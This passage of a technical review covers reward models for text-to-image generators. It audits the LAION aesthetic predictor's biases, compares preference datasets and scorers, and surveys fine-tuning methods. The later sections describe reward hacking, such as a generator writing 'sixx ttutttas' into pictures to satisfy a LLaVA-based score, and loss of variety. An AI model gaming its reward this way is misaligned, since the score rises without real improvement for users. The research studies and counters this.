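| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 15 | 0 | 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 7 | 0 | 30,011 |

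Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that it judges the world's art by white, Western taste. They allow that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern, but their figures suggest that this preference explains most of it. Greek and Roman art, which Western taste has prized for centuries, ranks last. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. No images in the latter group score above 6, but at the rate for European sculpture and decorative art, only about two would, so the difference could easily be chance.

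How museums photograph their collections may also matter. A mask or a bowl usually appears alone against a plain background, and the predictor scores only that photograph and can't judge the object as a visitor would.

Still, flatness doesn't explain everything. The museum also owns many Chinese landscape paintings, which are flat too, yet the 60 images in its Asian Art department that scored above 6.5 appear to be the 60 Japanese prints. A fairer test of regional preference would compare only paintings and prints across regions. Even if the format is the cause, a dataset filtered at 6.5 will contain almost no African art.

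The effect on the original Stable Diffusion was milder, because its developers set the threshold at 5. More than half of the European paintings and nearly half of the Asian works would pass, but most of the Islamic, Greek and Roman works would still fail.

### Is it a score for photorealism?

In WikiArt, the predictor favours recognisable scenes over abstract ones:

| WikiArt category | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more | Images |
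|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 | 4,602 |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 693 | 14,112 |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 505 | 13,358 |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 | 4,968 |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 | 13,060 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 | 10,733 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 | 2,235 |
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 | 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 | 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 | 762 |
| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 0 | 107 |
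| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 | 479 |

Much of the cityscapes' lead comes from Cortès and Blanchard, who painted Paris streets. If WikiArt classes all their pictures as cityscapes, removing those pictures cuts the share of cityscapes scoring above 6.5 from 12% to 4%, about the same share as for landscapes and portraits.

A bias towards conventional, easily recognised scenes seems to explain the predictor's scores for art better than photorealism does. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism", and trace this to the large share of photographs in the training data. But Impressionist paintings score as well as realist ones, and Hokusai's prints score well although their outlines and flat colour look nothing like photographs. Dalí painted strange things in realistic detail, and his median score is below Picasso's. A bias towards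 conventional scenes would also follow from the training data if raters do disagree more about unconventional photographs. Baidu's report adds that the predictor overrates anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images, although it shows only a few examples.

### What captions can show

For LAION's own images, Taylor and colleagues counted words in the captions. They measured whether a term is more common above 6.5 than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information:

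PMI = log( P(term and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(term) × P(score ≥ 6.5)) )

A value of zero means that the threshold doesn't change how common a term is. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 captions, about 2.5% of those above the threshold. Terms for men and for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people had values below zero. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass the threshold than those that mention Jews or Muslims.

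Some of these counts are so small that a single website with a few suitable pictures could change the result. Above the threshold, "gay" appears in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "bisexual" in 2. People also leave out of captions what they take for granted. Taylor and colleagues note that writers seldom mention that someone is white, which may be why captions that mention Asians or Africans pass more often than those that mention Europeans. The word "white" is also ambiguous, since it can describe objects as well as people.

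The predictor never reads captions, so any gap between "women" and "men" must come from the pictures, which may differ in much more than gender. For example, captions about women might more often accompany portraits and fashion photographs, and captions about men might more often accompany news photographs. Taylor and colleagues connect the gap to the male gaze, the tradition in Western art of depicting women for a male viewer. Word counts can't establish that connection because they don't show how the women are depicted, but they do show that filtering at 6.5 changes who is in a dataset.

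Researchers can test whether a trait itself affects the score by changing only that trait within a picture. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) did this with skin tone, lightening and darkening the skin in photographs of 210 real faces. The predictor tended to score the original higher than the lightened or darkened versions. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture lowered the score about as much, so the predictor was mainly penalising the alteration. It had seemed to score darker skin higher on 54 computer-generated faces, but that pattern disappeared on the real ones. The method covers only skin lightness, and it can't easily be applied to gender because changing gender alters too many pixels.

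### How much came from one man's taste

Taylor and colleagues also studied how LAION made the predictor, using its announcement, code, datasets and an unlisted YouTube video they found through LAION's Discord server. In the video, Schuhmann says he built the predictor alone. He picked the linear model by "visual inspection" and included each dataset once because that suited his "subjective taste". They argue that the predictor therefore follows the taste of one white Western man, and that this may explain its biases.

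The video is good evidence that Schuhmann made the final choices by eye, but weak evidence that those choices caused the patterns in the audit. He supplied few, if any, of the ratings. The versions he compared had been trained on similar data, so the ones he rejected might well have ranked the museum's pictures in much the same order. The contest voters and the Discord volunteers are more likely sources of the patterns. So is CLIP, because the predictor can score images only on what CLIP's embedding contains. Taylor and colleagues say the documents don't establish why Schuhmann chose these datasets.

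Researchers could test these causes separately, because the code and the ratings are public. They could retrain the predictor without the contest photographs, or with the nonlinear steps restored, and score the museum's collection again. Thoukydidis and hlky report in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE* that hlky has already retrained the predictor on the same ratings with a larger CLIP network. If that version ranks the museum's departments differently, some of the bias comes from CLIP.

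## Collecting choices between generated images: ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPS

The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't measure whether a picture shows what the user asked for. In 2023, several groups began to train reward models on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. Sharing a prompt makes the choice depend less on which subject someone prefers and more on how well each image turned out.

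| Collection | Who chose | Source of the prompts | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | Stable Diffusion users | 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 users of a web app | The same users | 583,747 pairs |
| HPS | 2,659 Discord users | The same users | 25,205 picks from two to four images |
| HPS v2 | 50 paid labellers | Stable Diffusion users' prompts, rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | 798,090 pairs |

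### Hired annotators, app users and chat logs

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a professional labelling company. They chose 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public archive of prompts and images from a Stable Diffusion server on Discord, and took four to nine images for each. An annotator first rated every image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. Fidelity meant that things had the right form, such as a unicorn with one horn. The annotator then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two in a slot. A ranking of four images gives six pairs in which one image is preferred, or fewer if images share a slot.

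Annotators followed a written guide that usually put fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt, so the data reflects that rule as well as their own taste. Applicants had to pass a test, and the researchers turned away those who agreed too little with them and with the other annotators. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to someone else. These steps make the choices more consistent but also pull them towards the researchers' own judgement.

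*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collects choices from people who write their own prompts. Its web app shows a user two images for a prompt they have just written, and the user picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, this design produced more agreement and kept people more engaged than showing four images or forbidding ties.

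The app's users got no training, so the researchers controlled quality by catching abuse. They required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who chose implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. They also limited the influence of enthusiasts by capping each user at 1,000 choices, though they raised the cap from time to time. Each choice carries an anonymous user number, so researchers can also use the data to study individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal reward models to the 631 users with the most choices.

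Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the first Human Preference Score (HPS) without collecting new judgements. For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, they downloaded the history of a Discord channel where a bot generates images on request. The bot usually returns four images, and the user can send one back for refinement. The researchers counted that image as the user's choice. Nobody instructed these users or checked their choices, and some may have sent back an image to have a flaw fixed rather than because they liked it best.

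Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers for *Human Preference Score v2*. They also used ChatGPT to rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence, because Stable Diffusion users pile up style words, sometimes contradictory ones, and 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the same artist, Greg Rutkowski. The labellers then ranked images from different generators. Their instructions were to put beauty and freedom from distortion first, and to favour the image that better matched the prompt when images were about equally attractive.

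Candidate annotators ranked 300 groups of images as a test. About 61% passed, and unusual choices were acceptable if the candidate could explain them. One person ranked each group of training images, but ten ranked each group in the test set, so their agreement can be measured.

Wu and colleagues also found that Pick-a-Pic overrepresents some prompts. About 35% of its choices involve prompts that appear more than 50 times, although these make up under 5% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues had anticipated this problem and gave frequent prompts less weight in training.

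### Turning CLIP or BLIP into a scorer

CLIP already has most of what a scorer needs. Its two encoders turn the picture and the prompt into vectors, and the score measures how well they match:

score = T × (prompt vector · image vector)

where T is a multiplier that CLIP learned in its original training.

Kirstain and colleagues turned CLIP into their reward model, PickScore. In each round of training, they scored both images in each pair against the prompt, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability, and adjusted CLIP's two encoders to make the user's actual choice more probable. For a tie, the target was 50%. Training took 4,000 rounds of 128 pairs, less than one pass through the data, and finished within an hour on eight processors.

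The trained scorer still computes how closely an image's vector matches the prompt's, but the score now also reflects people's preferences. A portrait showing a hand with six fingers may fit the prompt "portrait of a woman" perfectly, but training pushes its vector away from the prompt's because people rejected the image.

HPS v2 is trained in nearly the same way, and its experiments show that most of what the model learned was about images. The full version predicts 83.3% of choices in its test set. Accuracy was still 82.9% with CLIP's text encoder frozen, but fell to 78.4% with the image encoder frozen.

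ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network trained on images and captions. BLIP combines its two inputs earlier than CLIP does, using cross-attention, which lets each word of the prompt draw on the relevant parts of the picture. A small added network turns the result into a single score, and the loss is again Bradley–Terry. The model quickly began to overfit, memorising its training examples, so Xu and colleagues froze 70% of BLIP's layers. With rankings for 1,000 prompts, BLIP reached 63.1% accuracy, about the same as CLIP with 8,000.

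### Accuracy against agreement

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) compared eight scorers on the test sets of four collections. The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicted correctly. MPS and HPSv3 are newer models, described below. The last row shows how often one person's choice matched another's.

| Scorer | ImageReward test | HPS v2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv3 test |
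|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| LAION predictor | 57.4 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
| HPS | 61.2 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| One person | 65.3 | 78.1 | 68.0 | – |

Most of the gap between HPS v2's 83% accuracy and ImageReward's 65% comes from the image pairs in their test sets. ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion, so the two images in a pair are often about equally good. HPS v2's test set mixes images from nine generators of very different quality. Its labellers agreed 93% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with images from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion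 1.4. A model can get many of HPS v2's pairs right by recognising the output of a poor generator, and even the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, gets 77% right.

Several scorers beat the last row, but they aren't necessarily better judges than people, because a score that predicts the majority's choice matches a random person more often than another person does. If two people agree 65.3% of the time, the best single score for everyone could match a random person up to 78% of the time. For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues also compared each person with the average ranking of all the labellers. People matched that ranking 85.0% of the time, and the model matched it 83.3% of the time.

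The figures for ImageReward are harder to interpret. The researchers measured agreement on 40 prompts but tested the model on 466 others, whose labels came from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than most did. The researchers also report that a single annotator matched the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time, which is odd because a majority should be easier to match than one random annotator.

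Pick-a-Pic has no figure for agreement between users, because each user judged their own images. The 68.0% measures how accurately the researchers' friends and colleagues guessed the users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% superhuman, but note that these guessers didn't know what the user had in mind. The test also has only 500 choices, so each figure has a random error of about 2 points, nearly as large as PickScore's lead. Chance on this test is 56.8% instead of 50%, because a scorer gets half a point when it predicts a tie and the user made a choice.

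Results were similar for HPS on its original task of finding the image that a Discord user had sent back. It succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people and 26.1% for random guessing.

Kirstain and colleagues generated many images for a prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Raters preferred it to an ordinary output 71% of the time, and 85% of the time they preferred it to the image that the LAION predictor scored highest.

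### A larger model and a wider range of images

By 2025, generators had improved so much that the images in older collections no longer resembled their output. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on 1.17 million pairs, which include images from newer generators, photographs from the web and choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial generator. The photographs extend the range of quality upwards, since earlier collections had no images better than generators could produce. To qualify, annotators had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each annotated pair, and the researchers trained only on the near-unanimous verdicts for these pairs.

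This filter removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. An aesthetic predictor had already chosen the photographs, keeping the top tenth in each category. Both steps favour images with wide appeal, which may be one reason HPSv3 gives unconventional art low scores.

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters that processes the image and prompt together. A small network on top outputs an expected score and a spread for each image. To predict a choice, HPSv3 averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the range of scores that the two spreads allow. A wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%, which lets the model represent uncertainty about difficult pairs and reduces the effect of mistaken labels on training.

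The larger model made most of the difference. On the HPSv3 test, the seven-billion-parameter version reached 76.9% and a two-billion-parameter version 66.3%. CLIP, trained under the same conditions, reached 63.5%, no better than the older HPS v2, which wasn't trained on the new data. The spread added 0.6 points on this test and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic. Ma and colleagues didn't train the large model on an older collection alone, so the value of the wider data by itself is unclear.

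Vision-language models can also reason in words before they judge. In *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards*, Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) trained one to do this with reinforcement learning. The model scored 64.9% on the ImageReward test, about the same as ImageReward itself. When trained on a quarter of HPS v2's training data, it scored 65.4% on choices from that dataset, far below HPS v2's 83.3%. The written reasoning gives users an explanation for each verdict, but it hasn't made the verdicts more accurate in these tests.

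### Separate scores for beauty, detail and the prompt

An overall score doesn't show why one image was preferred to another. The more beautiful image may show one boat when the prompt asked for two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore collected separate judgments of aesthetics, quality of detail, match with the prompt and overall preference for each of 918,315 image pairs. Three annotators judged each pair, and inspectors rechecked a fifth of the work.

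Their model, MPS, produces all four scores with one network. Each score has a list of related words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics. MPS compares this list with the prompt and lets the image features attend only to the relevant prompt words. A developer can rank the same images by beauty or by accuracy to the prompt without training a second model. MPS is only slightly more accurate than HPS v2 at predicting overall preference, with 83.5% on the HPS v2 test compared with 83.3%.

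Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, go much further and break the judgement of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the details are refined. Annotators answered them for 48,000 images, and the researchers trained a vision-language model to give the same answers. The score is a weighted count of the yeses:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

Here x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers learned the weights from 44,000 human choices between images, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Users can see which answers raised an image's score and by how much, which is impossible with PickScore or HPS.

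Annotators gave the same answer to these questions 89% of the time, far more often than people agree on which image is better. Part of that agreement is probably due to easy questions, where most images get the same answer. If 90% of images deserve a yes, two people who each say yes at random 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time. But people who disagree about a picture's appeal could plausibly still agree about whether its hands are deformed.

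The split lowers accuracy somewhat on the HPS v2 test, where VisionReward gets 81.7%. It is mainly useful for training generators, because a developer can require that one quality not improve by making another worse. To test this on a video generator, Xu and colleagues kept only the training pairs in which one output did at least as well as the other on every dimension. Ordinary training raised the overall score but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.73 to 1.70, while training on the stricter pairs raised the prompt-matching score to 1.77. VisionReward produced these scores, so they show that the method controls the score but don't show whether viewers noticed a difference.

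### Training on the choices directly

Wallace and colleagues, who published Diffusion-DPO in 2024, used it to train an image generator directly on Pick-a-Pic's pairs. (Researchers also use HPS and PickScore as rewards in reinforcement learning.) The method adds noise to both pictures in a pair and has two networks predict that noise: the generator in training and a frozen copy of the original. The gain on a picture is the original's squared error minus the new generator's. The loss is

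−log σ( k × (gain on the preferred picture − gain on the rejected picture) )

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and k sets how strongly the training holds the generator to the original. The generator lowers the loss by getting better at denoising the pictures people chose, compared with the ones they rejected. It can even get worse at both, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one.

Xu and colleagues repeated this training on SDXL, an open generator, and used VisionReward to look for side effects. In 10,000 of Pick-a-Pic's pairs, the preferred images differed from the rejected ones on several of 18 fine-grained qualities, and the trained generator was also biased on several of them. When someone picks an image for its colours, their choice also unintentionally favours its other qualities.

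VisionReward's developers also ran a human evaluation in which five annotators compared outputs from SDXL after DPO training on different sets of pairs. The version trained on pairs selected with VisionReward did better than the one trained on Pick-a-Pic's human choices. The developers were testing their own model, but the result suggests that filtering raw choices with a reward model can sometimes improve on them.

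### Why richly detailed images lose marks

A prompt such as "a cat on a roof" leaves almost everything about the picture open. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, asked language models to expand 800 short prompts with fitting details of style and atmosphere. They then generated images from both versions with six generators. All the CLIP- and BLIP-based scorers gave the detailed images lower average marks, whichever generator had made them. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

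| Scorer | Short prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.356 | 0.334 |
| BLIP (image–text match) | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| ImageReward | 1.038 | 0.955 |
| PickScore | 21.95 | 21.85 |
| HPS | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| LAION predictor | 6.40 | 6.70 |

Ba and colleagues trace the drop to the way these networks measure a match. Details that the prompt doesn't mention move the picture's vector away from the prompt's, towards some longer caption that would fit better. They express this with a formula:

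CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information, and an image contains 16, including all 4 from the prompt. Its score is 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. A richer image with 36 units, again including all 4, scores only 4/√(4 × 36), or 0.33. The formula is a rough analogy, since CLIP compares learned vectors and doesn't measure information. But it explains why the LAION predictor, which scores the image without the prompt, is the only scorer in the table that rates the detailed versions higher.

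Training on human choices weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, PickScore's drop of 0.10 amounts to a 52% preference for the plainer image, and ImageReward's drop is about as small. A better generator easily outweighs this effect. When Ba and colleagues compared detailed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred from older generators, PickScore scored the detailed ones higher 75% of the time, compared with only 53% for CLIP.

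The low marks also may not be mistakes. Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed images were better and didn't ask people to choose between them and the plain ones. Some users want only what they asked for, and the annotators for MPS were told to look for redundant content when judging how well an image matched its prompt.

The same assumption lies behind the two scorers Ba and colleagues propose as a remedy. ICT measures only how much of the prompt the image contains, so extra details don't lower the score. HP scores the image without using the prompt. Both reach about 88% accuracy on the researchers' benchmark, but two-thirds of that figure comes from pairs in which the detailed image counts as the winner by definition, and both score 100% on those pairs. On the real choices of Pick-a-Pic users, ICT and HP get 65%, about the same as untrained CLIP, while PickScore gets 75%. The 88% is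 therefore not evidence that people agree unusually well about these images.

A test with ten annotators and 300 prompts provides better support. The annotators preferred images from a generator tuned against HP to those from the untuned generator 71% of the time, and to those from a PickScore-tuned generator 62% of the time. Tuning against HP may have changed more than the level of detail in the images.

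### The leading scorers

HPSv3 has the strongest results among the public scorers compared here, leading on three of the four test sets in the accuracy table. MPS leads on the fourth by less than a point. VisionReward also has a result on the HPS v2 test, almost 4 points below HPSv3.

These rankings depend heavily on pairs from different generators. A developer who tunes a generator needs a score that can rank images from that one generator, which is harder. The VisionReward paper tested this on 500 pairs of SDXL images but left out HPSv3. VisionReward predicted 59.5% of the choices, PickScore 57.6%, HPS v2 55.6% and MPS 50.7%. With so few pairs, VisionReward's lead over PickScore could easily be chance, and MPS did no better than guessing.

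## Early experiments in fine-tuning Stable Diffusion against a score

In 2023, researchers began to train Stable Diffusion directly against scores like these, some with reinforcement learning and others with the score's gradient. Both approaches reached very high scores but eventually produced pictures with obvious faults. The usual test was to raise the LAION predictor's score on prompts consisting only of the name of a common animal, such as "wolf" or "llama".

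### DDPO: denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). It tries to maximise the average score of the generator's pictures:

J(θ) = average of r(x₀, c)

Here θ stands for the generator's weights, c for the prompt, x₀ for the finished picture and r for the score.

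Diffusion models have no simple formula for the probability of a finished picture, so DDPO treats each of the 50 denoising steps as a separate decision. At step t, the generator has a noisy picture xₜ and predicts a slightly cleaner one. The sampler then adds a little random noise to the prediction, which gives xₜ₋₁. The probability of each step therefore follows a bell curve, which is easy to calculate, and the direction that raises J is

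∇J(θ) = average of Σₜ r(x₀, c) ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

In each round, the generator makes 256 pictures and the scorer rates them. DDPO then calculates how many standard deviations each score is above or below the average for that prompt. If wolf pictures average 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a picture that scores 6.4 gets +1.25 and one that scores 5.5 gets −1. Training makes all 50 steps that led to the first picture more probable and all 50 that led to the second less probable.

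DDPO needs only the final number, so the score can be anything a computer can calculate. Black and colleagues tried four scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Score | Prompts | How the pictures changed |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 45 animals | From naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings |
| Small file size | 398 animals | Backgrounds vanished and surfaces became smooth |
| Large file size | 398 animals | Sharp edges and fine noise appeared, and eventually only noise was left |
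| Match with the prompt | 45 animals, each doing one of three activities | A closer match, in a cartoon-like style |

For the last score, a vision-language model called LLaVA described each picture, and a program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Training on this score worked for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator had never drawn successfully. It failed for prompts that asked for a specific number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number, and LLaVA's description followed the text. For example, one picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

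### DRaFT: following the gradient back to the weights

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, maximise the same average score but write the picture as a function of the weights:

J(θ) = average of r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c)

Here x_T is the starting noise and "sample" is the whole denoising process. Their sampler adds no further noise along the way, so the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. A computer can therefore trace the score's gradient back from the pixels, through the decoder and the denoising steps, to the weights. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that raises the score:

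θ ← θ + η ∇r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c)

where η sets the size of the move. Clark and colleagues call this method direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT). DDPO learns a single number from each picture, while DRaFT learns which way to change every pixel, and it raised the LAION predictor's score more than 200 times faster.

The calculation needs the network's intermediate results from every denoising step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe a similar method called AlignProp. They estimate that a direct implementation would need about a terabyte of memory. Both teams save memory by recomputing most of the intermediate results instead of storing them. They also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Together, these techniques reduce AlignProp's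 memory use to 15 gigabytes.

DRaFT improved when Clark and colleagues sent the gradient back through only the last denoising step, because over many steps the gradient can grow out of control. The same network performs every step, so what it learns from the last one changes the whole process. The best version, DRaFT-LV, averages the last step's gradient over several noisy copies of each picture. These are average HPS v2 scores on that score's own test prompts:

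| Generator | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 0.270 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best untuned generator in the comparison | 0.279 |
| DRaFT through all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT through the last step | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| DRaFT-LV, trained on PickScore instead of HPS v2 | 0.287 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite with AlignProp, which did better when it sent the gradient back through a random number of steps, up to 50, than through only the last one. The best choice seems to depend on training details.

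In the last row of the table, training on PickScore raised the HPS v2 score only about a fifth as much as training on HPS v2 itself, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gain is real. Some of the gap is expected, because the two scores were trained on different people's choices. But much of the rest probably comes from quirks of HPS v2 that have little to do with what people like.

### What happened when training went on

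The LAION predictor's scores rose furthest. Clark and colleagues report that DDPO reached 7.4 after the predictor had scored 50,000 pictures, a figure they got from DDPO's developers because the original results came from faulty code. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran their own comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and tested each generator on animals that were not in its training prompts as well as on those that were:

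| Method | Animals used in training | New animals |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 |

An average of 8.94 is far above the predictor's scores for real art, including the Paris street scenes that scored well in the audit described earlier. Few pictures in its training data can have had average human ratings near 9, so the predictor is extrapolating at this level. Because its formula is linear, the score keeps rising as a picture's embedding moves in the "better" direction, whether or not people would still see an improvement.

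Clark and colleagues saw the pictures improve at first, but the generator later made nearly the same high-scoring picture repeatedly. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient back through all the steps every time, AlignProp produced the same image for every prompt after only two passes through the training prompts. To prevent this, they sent the gradient back through a random number of steps instead.

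The style of the pictures depended on the score. Clark and colleagues found that HPS v2 led to more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. A generator trained on a mixture of HPS v2, PickScore and the LAION predictor almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. But the trained generator also added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training a generator to produce large image files caused a more visible error, an octopus with more than eight arms.

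### Why variety disappears

Clark and colleagues blame the collapse on flaws in the scores. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the objective is at fault. The objective J, which DDPO and DRaFT share, contains nothing that rewards variety. If one picture of a wolf scores 8.0 and another scores 7.9, the generator with the highest possible average makes only the first, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

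By this argument, researchers often use the term "reward hacking" for two separate problems. A better score would stop a generator from writing "sixx ttutttas" above its turtles, but the generator could still draw the same high-quality turtle every time.

The argument describes where training would end if it continued forever, but in practice the result also depends on the training method. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), a standard reinforcement learning method produced the least varied pictures for all four animals shown. LOOP, a method that compares each picture with the average of others, reached higher aesthetic scores and kept more variety.

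Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety. First, they randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the pictures still collapsed. The 2024 analysis suggests this failed because it only replaces the score with another one, which has its own best picture. They then added a bonus for differences between the pictures in a batch. The pictures became more varied, but also overly stylised, and their aesthetic scores fell. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also adds a bonus for variety, but caps it so that the generator can't keep increasing its reward by making its pictures more different.

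### Are gradient methods more prone to reward hacking?

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) states that reinforcement learning is less prone to over-optimisation than gradient methods but needs more images to learn from.

A plausible reason for this is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator already produces, while a gradient can point to changes that the generator would never have produced by chance. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare these changes to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny alteration to a picture changes a classifier's answer. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by tuning a generator until a classifier labelled its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures.

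Kim and Sim measured how "sharp" a score is, meaning how far it can fall when a picture changes very slightly. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 with DRaFT and tracked two held-out scores. The sharper HPS v2 became around the generated pictures, the lower these scores were, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. That doesn't prove that sharpness does the damage, because both could simply change as training goes on. Their remedy is better evidence. It replaces the score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of the picture:

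r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), for all small changes δ

This rule removes gains that depend on an exact pattern of pixels but keeps gains from better composition. The method estimates the minimum with one small step against the gradient, and it also tests small changes to the generator's weights. HPS v2 and the held-out scores rose together with this rule, but without it the held-out scores fell while HPS v2 rose.

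Still, reinforcement learning produced both the noise and the fake turtle captions. It also appears safe partly because it learns slowly. When Zhang and colleagues made DDPO update the generator 100 times per round instead of twice, it learned faster but over-optimised more.

Comparing the methods at the same score is fairer. Zhang and colleagues looked at pictures from DDPO and AlignProp with aesthetic scores of about 7 and found that both sets had lost variety. AlignProp's pictures all had the same painted style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish".

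Raising the score with a gradient method can also make the pictures look better to people. Prabhudesai and colleagues tuned generators on HPS v2 and collected 500 human choices for each comparison. People thought AlignProp's pictures looked better than the untuned generator's 79% of the time, and better than DDPO's 82% of the time. By this measure, DDPO had produced little or no visible improvement. Gradient methods therefore seem to need closer monitoring mainly because they reach a given score much sooner. There is less evidence that they do more harm at the same score.

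### Stopping early or scaling back

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the pictures get worse. For the pictures in their paper, Black and colleagues used the last saved version of each generator before it visibly deteriorated. A person has to judge every training run this way, and the right moment to stop can differ between prompts. They trained one generator on four prompts using ImageReward, with the LAION predictor as a held-out score. Within 25,000 scored pictures, the held-out score had begun to fall for "four wolves in the park" but not clearly for the other three prompts.

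LoRA makes it possible to undo part of the tuning afterwards. If W is an original set of weights and BA is the change that training added, the tuned generator uses W + BA. Clark and colleagues instead use

W + αBA

where α is between 0 and 1. At 0 this is the original generator, at 1 it is the fully tuned one, and the pictures change smoothly in between. For their generator trained on three scores, they chose 0.75.

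They compared this scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty by training on HPS v2 and checking PickScore. Scaling gave the best trade-off between the two scores. It also lets a developer try many values of α after a single training run, while each strength of KL penalty needs its own run. However, HPS v2 and PickScore started from the same version of CLIP and may share some of its flaws, so PickScore could miss damage that people would notice.

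### TDPO-R: a separate reward for each step

DDPO gives all 50 steps the same credit for the final score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this encourages over-optimisation, because early and late steps do different work. Their method, temporal diffusion policy optimisation (TDPO), trains a small extra network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partly denoised picture. The reward for a step is

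final score − critic's prediction at that step

If the critic predicts a score of 6.0 from a half-finished image of a wolf and the finished image scores 6.4, the reward for that step is 0.4. TDPO also updates the generator separately for each step.

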